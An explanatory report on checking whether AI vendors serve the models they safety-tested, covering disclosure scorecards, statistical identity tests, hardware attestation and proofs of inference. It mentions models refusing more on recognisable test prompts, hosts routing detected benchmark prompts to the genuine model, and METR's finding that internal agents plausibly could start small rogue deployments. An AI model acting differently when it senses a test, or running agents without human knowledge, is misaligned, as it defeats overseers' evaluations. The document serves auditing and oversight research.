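A model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test, even if the vendor intended no deceit. Safety training uses many examples of dangerous requests, often in a similar style, and a model can learn to be especially careful with that style. It would then refuse more often on a standard test than with real users.

GAO's tests may show this problem. According to Brinsa, the investigators began with prepared prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots. The investigators succeeded only after they began to improvise. If they had stopped before then, they would have recorded four passes. The models may have recognised familiar test material, but the improvised prompts may also have suited each conversation better.

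A tester can look for the effect by writing each request in two ways, once in the style of a published test and once as an ordinary user would put it. Suppose Helper complies with four of 200 dangerous requests in the first style and 20 of 200 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the published-test style makes Helper look safer than it is with ordinary users. The tester still wouldn't know whether Helper recognised a test or the everyday wording just made the requests seem less dangerous. Equal results wouldn't rule out the effect, because Helper might have recognised both versions as tests.

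## Whether the model that was tested is the model being served

A vendor's test results apply to a customer's product only if the vendor tested that version. To check this, customers need a chain of custody, a term borrowed from the handling of criminal evidence. For an AI product, it means a checkable link from the system described in a safety report to the system customers use.

### What companies disclose about versions

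In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a study of how often such a link exists. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

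Their scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can lock in the exact version they use and whether the company announces changes in a model's behaviour. Another four questions apply only to hosts. The evidence had to come from public documents, terms of service or ordinary use of the API, so unpublished records earned no credit.

A single rater did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't rate the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. This is a problem for the totals, which ran from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. It is less of a problem for the zeros in the table below, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documents and archived web pages for a counterexample before recording that no company did something.

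| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes safety test results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a way to stay on one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, partly |
| Lets an outsider trace a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |
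| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Anthropic is the one partial success. It says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest results across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a cautious way to estimate danger, but those figures don't describe the product on sale.

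Changelogs don't reliably show whether a model has changed since it was tested. Eight of the nine companies publish one, but only three or four (the study gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flag changes that affect safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it runs on.

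### Following one model from its safety report to the API

GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. Suppose a hospital's software uses GPT-5, and an auditor wants to know whether the results in the 40-page system card apply to the model the software uses. The card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

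The auditor can't treat the model name in a response as independent evidence, because OpenAI's own software fills it in. Looking for the content policy that applied during the tests wouldn't help either, because OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, not particular snapshots. If she had the prompts, she could rerun some of the tests and compare the scores. However, OpenAI's terms restrict uses connected with competing products, which might deter her if she also works for a rival.

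None of this suggests that OpenAI tested one model and sold another. The company could fix the first problem by naming the dated snapshot on the card. Even then, the name would identify only the model, and OpenAI could still change the filters around it.

The hospital might also reach the model through a host, which adds another uncertainty. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can refuse different requests on the two services. Hosts can also quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed how far it had quantized each model.

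Replicate comes closest to a working chain of custody. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a file fingerprint of the kind used to compare software packages, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash of the version she tests, and a customer can later use it to request that same version. If Replicate runs the files that match the hash, the customer gets a bit-for-bit copy of what the evaluator tested. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run those files, because only evidence from the server itself, such as hardware attestation, could confirm it.

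The example does show that linking a test to a version is practical. Vendors that keep their weights secret could print a hash of the tested weights in the system card, which wouldn't reveal the weights themselves. Outsiders couldn't check the hash on their own, but an inspector with inside access could do so later, and the vendor couldn't quietly change its account of what it had tested.

### Terms of service that may forbid testing

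Testers also face legal risk. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, by banning use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also bans benchmarking.

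The count of six probably makes the restrictions look stricter than they are for most testers. A university researcher who measures refusal rates isn't building a rival product, and a company that sued her would look bad. But a vendor can close her account without suing. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. A small auditing firm that has a vendor's rival as a client would have more reason to worry.

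Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the vendor within a set period. Giving notice after testing would be safer than giving it before, because a dishonest vendor with advance notice could treat the testers' accounts differently. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude buyers who test a product before signing a contract, even though they have one of the best reasons to test it.

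### When a vendor should have to disclose a change

Existing rules, including the EU's, often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without specifying how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers but leave the exact thresholds open.

A capability trigger would require the vendor to repeat the full safety evaluation if a change moved the model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly altered its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gave it a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the vendor to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shifted past a threshold while its name stayed the same. A component trigger would require the vendor to disclose in a log, within a fixed time, any change to something around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or a routing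 rule.

Suppose Helper's vendor raises its filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which lets the clinic login request through. The component trigger would apply immediately, but the capability trigger would apply only if the fixed safety prompts included enough requests scoring between 0.5 and 0.7.

A vendor could also tune its filter to the fixed prompts, as with any published list. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though they don't expect either to solve the problem fully. The component trigger is harder to game this way because it doesn't depend on a score. But outsiders would rely on the vendor to report its own changes, and a vendor that adjusts its prompts every day could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

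Outsiders could look for drift without waiting for the vendor to report it. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, mostly to catch hosts and resellers that advertise one model and serve another.

### How a statistical identity test works

The tester collects one set of answers from a source she trusts, called the reference, and another from the endpoint she wants to check, which is an address to which customers' software sends requests. She starts by assuming that both sets come from the same model with the same settings. This assumption is called the null hypothesis, and she will reject it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Models choose their words partly at random, so the two sets will differ somewhat even if the null hypothesis is true. A two-sample test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

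Suppose a tester asks two copies of a model to flip a coin. The trusted copy answers "heads" 800 times out of 1,000, and a reseller's copy answers "heads" 30 times out of 50. If the copies were the same, she would expect about 40 heads from the reseller's. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, so she can reject the hypothesis that the copies are the same. If the reseller's copy had answered "heads" 39 times, she couldn't reject it, but a different model might also answer "heads" 80% of the time, so testers use several questions.

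Longer answers need a different measure, because two long answers are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up two answers and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If k(a, b) is that count, x and x′ are reference answers to a prompt, and y and y′ are the endpoint's answers to it, the distance between the two sets is

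D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If two answers from the same source match in 6 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match in 4, then D = 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. If both sources are the same model, D should be close to zero. To judge whether 4 is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate D, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 10 of the shuffles give a D of 4 or more, she can reject the hypothesis that the sources are the same model at the 1% level.

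In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test typically caught a quantized or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 1% significance level, fewer than one of the 31 would be expected to fail by chance. Together AI, which was co-founded by Liang, one of the researchers, passed every test, and the researchers disclosed the connection.

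Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But a difference doesn't show that a company swapped the model, because quantization or a fault in the host's software can also change the answers.

### Why honest endpoints can fail

Companies run the same model with different settings, which they often don't document. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and may add a repetition penalty or a default system prompt. A tester who compares an endpoint that serves the claimed model with a copy that uses other settings may therefore correctly find a statistical difference in their outputs but be wrong to suspect a different model.

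Even removing the randomness doesn't make the answers identical. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set two models to always pick the most likely next token. They sent 100 prompts to various commercial services and to their own copies of the models, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences between the services' software and tiny variations in how graphics chips calculate.

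A trivial formatting difference can also cause a false alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test from Gao and colleagues rejected one host's version of a Mistral model every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

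Zhu and colleagues' own test is less sensitive to such details. They send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once and to a trusted local copy 100 times. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, and see where the endpoint's answer ranks among the local copy's 100. The ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, and bunching means the endpoint is running something different.

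With its false-alarm rate set at 5%, this test had an average detection rate of 86% to 90% for a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The average covers every share of affected requests, from none to all. For mild quantization of two of the three models, the detection rate was about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test could not distinguish the quantized models from the originals.

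### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Newer tests use very short answers, which are cheap to collect. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 usually picks 47 and Llama 3.3 usually picks 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used such patterns to fingerprint 165 models. Collecting about 326,000 answers to ten kinds of question in four languages cost $34.

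Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3% when the test uses all 40 combinations of question and language, and 9.5% for a version that uses only 240 requests. The equal error rate is the error rate when the test is set to reject genuine models as often as it accepts false ones.

These rates are too high for one test alone to prove that a host is dishonest. Suppose an auditor uses the cheaper version on 100 endpoints, five of which are dishonest. She will flag four or five of the dishonest ones and about nine of the honest ones, so about two-thirds of the endpoints she flags will be honest. She should treat a flag as a reason to run a longer test and ask the host about its settings.

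Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two versions differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of *different* models did. He stresses that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain these differences, and he doesn't accuse the providers of fraud.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a similar test for relays, services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The test sends five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, at a total cost of less than five cents, and compares the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. For the four models studied most closely, it gave the correct result more than 99.5% of the time.

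That figure is easier to achieve than it seems. For each model, Miao and colleagues averaged the results for 15 substitutes and the genuine model, so false alarms count for only a sixteenth of the score. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged the genuine model 5% of the time would still score 99.7%.

*AgentProv* (2026) describes a test for models that work as agents. The tester gives the model a task and a set of tools, and records which tool it picks. The paper reports that this method detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions it compared. To judge this figure, a buyer would also need to know how often the method wrongly flags an endpoint that is serving the tested model.

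### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A dishonest reseller can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this with 5% of requests and a tester sends 250, about 12 of the answers will come from the cheaper model, and the tester won't know which ones.

Suppose also that one of her five questions asks for a random number, and that the genuine model answers 47 on 80% of attempts and the cheaper model on 20%. If the reseller had replaced the model completely, 47 would appear about 10 times in 50 answers instead of 40, and she would almost certainly notice. If the reseller had replaced it for only 5% of requests, the expected count would fall from 40 to 38.5. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction, so she would learn almost nothing. She would need about 1,400 answers to this question to detect the change four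 times out of five with a 5% false-alarm rate, even if she knew exactly how often the genuine model answers 47.

Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test from Gao and colleagues detected the substitution no better than chance.

It can help to examine answers one at a time, because a few of them may be very unlike anything the genuine model would write. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising each of the endpoint's answers is to it. The score for an answer is

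z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

They first find the temperature at which the scores average about zero. This removes much of the effect of honest differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. They then count the answers that score above 3. To set a limit for that count, they run the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and use the strictest limit that keeps false alarms at or below 5% for all of them.

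The method gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest. If the legitimate configurations had not included repetition penalties, it would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of tests.

The next table shows how often the method detected partial substitution for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, using answers of up to 400 tokens. Mei and colleagues created the test cases by mixing collected answers, so the rates don't come from real cases of resellers substituting models.

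| Cheaper model | 5% of 200 requests | 5% of 400 requests | 10% of 200 requests | 25% of 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 30% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Detection depends heavily on which model the reseller substitutes. A model from another company is easy to detect even at 5% substitution, while the previous release of the same model can be almost undetectable. A customer might not notice much loss of quality from the older release, but its safety training could be different, and the new release's system card wouldn't describe that training.

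### What the tests need and what they miss

All of these tests need something trustworthy for comparison.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | What the tester compares the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 | The model's weights, or answers saved earlier |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | The model's weights |
| Bruckner | 240 | Answers from a trusted endpoint |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Answers from a trusted endpoint |
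| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The model's weights |

For a model with secret weights, the trusted endpoint that testers compare against is normally the vendor's own API. They can use it to check a reseller, but not to check whether the vendor itself is serving the model in its system card, because both sets of outputs would come from the vendor.

A researcher can partly get around this by saving a model's answers on the day its system card comes out and repeating the test every month. She can then find out whether the model has changed since that day, but not whether it was the model the vendor had tested. Outside experts who test a model before its release could help by saving a few thousand ordinary answers and publishing them with their report. Anyone could then compare the finished product with the version the experts saw.

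*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further check that requires the vendor's cooperation. An auditor registers each model in advance and assigns it a secret list of words. A small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often in the summary of its reasoning that users see. The auditor can later count the words in a published summary to check whether it fits the advertised model, without any access to the vendor's servers. This verifies only the summary, so if the vendor produces summaries and answers separately, the registered model could write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer.

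A dishonest host may also recognise a test. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could detect well-known benchmark prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues make this harder by using ordinary prompts. Questions about random numbers are easy to reword, but a host that receives 50 in a row from one customer could still suspect a test.

For safety claims, the biggest gap is that the tests mostly measure the model and not the safeguards around it. A question about coin flips or favourite colours won't trigger a filter for weapons requests, so the vendor could switch that filter off and Helper would still pass the identity test.

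Changes to the system prompt affect identity tests unpredictably. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, in lowercase or in a particular format, it passed the identity test at most 1% of the time. Yet under some much larger changes, both DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every time. A failed test may therefore mean only that someone edited the prompt, and the test can't be relied on to detect such edits.

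To detect a change in a filter, a tester has to send requests that the filter is supposed to block. Suppose Helper blocked 90 of 100 such requests in June and blocks 70 of the same 100 in September. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, so the filter, the prompt or the model has changed. The tester needs the June results to make this comparison, but not the model's weights. She also needs an account that the vendor won't suspend for sending 100 dangerous requests, which is a practical reason to want a safe harbour.

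## Technical proof of what is running

Statistical identity tests compare a product's answers with trusted ones, so they can't check a vendor whose own API is the only source of trusted answers. The server can provide better evidence. Special hardware can sign a statement of which software it is running, or the vendor can attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. Companies already use the hardware method in consumer products, mainly to support privacy promises. The mathematical method is still a prototype.

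### Hashes, public logs and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, that outsiders can use to compare software packages. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a vendor that publishes the hash of a secret file can't later pass off a different file as the original.

A vendor that keeps its own list of hashes could quietly edit the list. A public log prevents this by linking each entry to the ones before it. If r₃ is the third record and H is the hash function, the log's third summary value is

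h₃ = H(h₂, r₃).

If the vendor changes entry r₃, the hash h₃ changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who saved h₃ or a later hash can detect the edit. Many real logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so that a phone can check one entry without downloading the rest. A dishonest vendor could still show customers one log and researchers another, so customers and researchers also need to compare the hashes they received.

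Attestation connects a log entry to a machine. The server's security chip holds a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. As the server starts, the chip records hashes of the software the server loads and signs them with the key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the chip's maker. The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the machine with encrypted memory, so that the server's operator can't read or alter what happens inside.

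### One request from start to finish

If the vendor of Helper used this method, a request would go through these steps:

1. The vendor builds a software image containing the operating system, the program that runs the model, and the filter. It calculates the image's hash, adds the hash to the public log and publishes the image for inspection.
2. A server starts from the image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
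3. The security chip signs a statement containing the hash of the running software and the server's public key.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in the log.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the message with the server's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The key in step 3 ensures that only the software named in the statement can decrypt the message. Without it, the vendor could show the phone a statement from a server running that software and then pass the message to a different server.

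If the vendor removed the filter, the image's hash would change, and phones would not send anything until the vendor logged the new hash. The vendor could still remove the filter, but doing so would leave a dated public record. Outsiders would also need a reproducible build to connect the image to readable source code.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers send their harder AI requests to a service called Private Cloud Compute. Apple's 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, promises that the service deletes users' data after answering and that even Apple's staff can't see it. An ordinary cloud service that made the same promise could start recording users' messages in a new version without outsiders noticing. Apple left general-purpose logging and remote-control tools out of its servers' software, and users' devices encrypt requests only to servers whose attested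 software appears in a public log.

Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant software update comes out first. Software could therefore handle users' requests for almost three months before researchers can read it. The log still prevents Apple from publishing a cleaned-up image later, because Apple has already committed to a hash.

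According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024), researchers can download the finished programs and read the source code of some important components, including the one that checks attestations. They can also run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on its servers, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. Because the Mac version comes with demonstration models, it is much less useful for finding out how Apple's production model answers dangerous requests than for studying what happens to a user's data.

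Apple has also commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over the service's provisioning system, and publishes the reports. Such an audit can cover the company's procedures, which researchers can't observe by studying the software.

At first, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers, so outsiders had to rely on a signature from the company they were checking. This partly changed in June 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components which could leak users' data now need attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker shouldn't be able to fake the attestation. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed.

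Apple phased in these protections over the summer, so early users of the Google servers may not have had all of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's. Apple decides which software its devices will trust on both kinds of server.

Meta's Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute also handle requests inside protected hardware. Comparing them fairly with Apple's service would require knowing whether outsiders can read the software or only see its hash, who keeps the log, and whether the user's device refuses to contact a server that isn't in the log. More such services may follow. OpenAI said in November that it was testing one, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

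### Attesting a test result

An attestation can cover a safety test too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when the vendor won't hand over its weights and the auditor won't reveal its questions. Both encrypt their material and send it to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs the test and produces one overall score. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, test code and questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

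When a customer later uses the product, another TEE loads the model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. This would be a working chain of custody, which none of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study provides.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time in the protected environment and 2.6% on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), a difference of one answer in 500. But its accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 51.4% in the protected environment and 58.9% on the GPU. The protected hardware had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed version. Hardware attestation can show that a compressed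 model came from a particular original, but not that the two refuse the same requests.

The prototype was also slow and expensive because it ran without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary GPU. (The paper's introduction puts the overhead at 21.7 times, but the prices in its results show that this leaves out the cost of the protection itself.) But a vendor would pay for the test only once per model version, and at the prototype's speed and price, a test using 150,000 tokens would cost about $9 and take 23 hours on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support attestation.

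A signed score shows which model took which test and what result it got. The questions may still be too easy, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Attesting a filter

A vendor could also attest a filter by including its code, weights and threshold in the software image. If Helper's vendor raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the image's hash would change and a new entry would appear in the log. Even if the vendor kept the image secret, outsiders would know that something had changed and when, so they could repeat their tests.

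This works only for settings inside the image. Vendors often control products through settings they can change remotely, such as the switches in Claude Code. Private Cloud Compute also has changeable settings. The table of contents of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, lists an appendix on services whose configuration can change while the system runs. A vendor that wants outsiders to trust its filter would have to fix the filter's threshold in the image or log every change to the threshold.

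The filter could also be in the image without running on every request. Anthropic's bioweapon filters worked but skipped contractors' chats that carried an "internal use" flag. An outsider would have to read the code to find an exception like that, because the hash would still be valid.

Finally, the vendor could run the same model on another server with no filter. Customers who check attestations would notice, but other people might use that server. One remedy would be to encrypt the weights and release the key only to servers that attest to running the filter. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs sketched a similar system in June 2025, in which a key server releases keys only to machines whose measured software matches the expected software. For this to convince outsiders, someone other than the vendor would probably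 have to run the key server, and the vendor couldn't keep an unencrypted copy of the weights.

### Proofs that don't depend on special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't require customers to trust a chip maker. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A customer who received a proof with each answer could detect the substitution by checking it.

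It may seem impossible to check billions of calculations without repeating them, but checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server has to multiply

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the server claims that it is C = [19 22; 43 51]. A checker can pick two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and compare A(Br) with Cr:

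A(Br) = (104, 236), but Cr = (104, 239).

The results differ, so the server's claim is false. The check would miss this error only if the second random number were zero, which is a one-in-two-billion chance if the checker picks from two billion numbers. For large matrices, the check takes far fewer multiplications than ordinary matrix multiplication. For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns each, it takes 75 million instead of 125 billion.

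Proof systems use more elaborate random checks, which also work when the checker can't see the matrices. The server has to commit to its results before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose an error that cancels out in the check. In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of the commitments, so the server can't pick them and the checker doesn't have to be online.

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but language models normally use rounded decimals. The rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token was the same in both versions at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the whole-number version scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on standard tests of knowledge and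 mathematics.

Those losses are small, but they matter for a safety claim. The proof covers the whole-number version, so a vendor that ran its safety tests on the original would have proved that it serves a model it never tested. It would need to run the tests again on the whole-number version.

### What the proofs cost

These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds, or about 44 minutes, to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a faster system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a whole inference on a model of that size. Proofs for small models can still be slow without a GPU. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took between 104 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens.

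Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Solberg's Sable runs on one GPU. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (about 44 per second) | About 111 tokens per second |
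| Overhead compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof checks | The whole reply | One token by default |

The FlashProve figures come from Solberg, except the overhead, which comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

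The last row makes the speeds hard to compare. FlashProve processes a window of up to 1,024 tokens, but by default it proves only that the committed model would have chosen the next token, so another model could have written the rest. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the vendor has cut short.

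Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If a hospital sent 10,000 such requests a day, proving all of them would cost $640. It could instead choose 100 at random after receiving the answers and ask the vendor to prove only those, for $6.40. If the vendor had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, the chance that none of the 100 sampled requests would be among them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The statistical tests, by contrast, could almost never detect a switch to the previous release of the same model at that rate. The vendor would have to agree in advance to prove any request the hospital picked, and to count a missing proof as a failure.

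Sable isn't suitable for secret models, however, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. At 100 proofs a day, that would take just over six months.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that needs less computation. The server takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals the numbers along a path through the model. The customer can verify that path in about 12 milliseconds. The check needs less computation because it covers only a sample of the calculation, so it may miss an error elsewhere. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

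*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove not only which model ran but also that the vendor used a particular hidden prompt and reasoning budget, without changing how the vendor normally serves the model. This could be very useful for checking safety claims, because an inspector could read the system prompt once and record its commitment, and customers could then confirm that the vendor was still using it. But a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song hasn't finished showing that the fastest version keeps everything secret.

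### What a valid proof leaves open

An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof identifies software or a model but doesn't show that either is safe. If Helper's filter misses half of all weapons requests, the vendor can log its hash, attest it on every server and prove every answer, and the filter will still miss half of them. Outsiders would at least know that a test of the filter applies to the product they are using.

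The proof system can contain mistakes. Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that FlashProve's protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret. Anthropic tested the software that carries out the protocol but didn't verify it with Lean, so a programming error could still let a false proof through.

Attestation also depends on the hardware maker and on the chip's resistance to tampering. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware, and NVIDIA's white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, according to noze. Physical attacks are a bigger problem for checking vendors than for protecting customers from hackers, because a vendor that runs its own data centre can open the servers at any time.

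Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which one to trust. A vendor would then have to break every maker's hardware to fake all the results. But each machine would hold a copy of the secret weights and test questions, so a thief would need to break only one machine.

Customers' data can also leak before it reaches the protected machine. The security researcher HD Moore recently put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. A gateway could have exposed the prompts on the way, so the disconnection doesn't prove that Phala's protected machines leaked anything. Customers can avoid that risk by having their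 own device check the attestation and encrypt the prompt. If they send readable text to a reseller, they have to trust the reseller too.

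## Inspection by third parties with inside access

An inspector with inside access can check whether a filter works and whether every message goes through it, neither of which attestation can show. She can read the code that decides which messages reach the filter, rerun the vendor's private tests, and ask engineers whether there are exceptions. An inspector at Anthropic could have found the gap in its bioweapon filters this way.

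Inside access also helps with claims that customers can't test at all. An inspector with the vendor's logs can recalculate how often safeguards trigger across all users. She can read the training code to check whether the reward code received the model's reasoning as input. She can also test the model without its safeguards.

Inspectors with inside access can examine some systems that never reach customers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly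 robust against security measures. METR could not have supported this conclusion by testing ChatGPT or Claude from outside.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of "frontier AI audits", in which an outside party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims, and its practices against relevant standards. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

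A vendor may protect its public chatbot well and an internal model much less, so an accurate report on the chatbot could give a misleading picture of the company. The proposed audit would therefore cover the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

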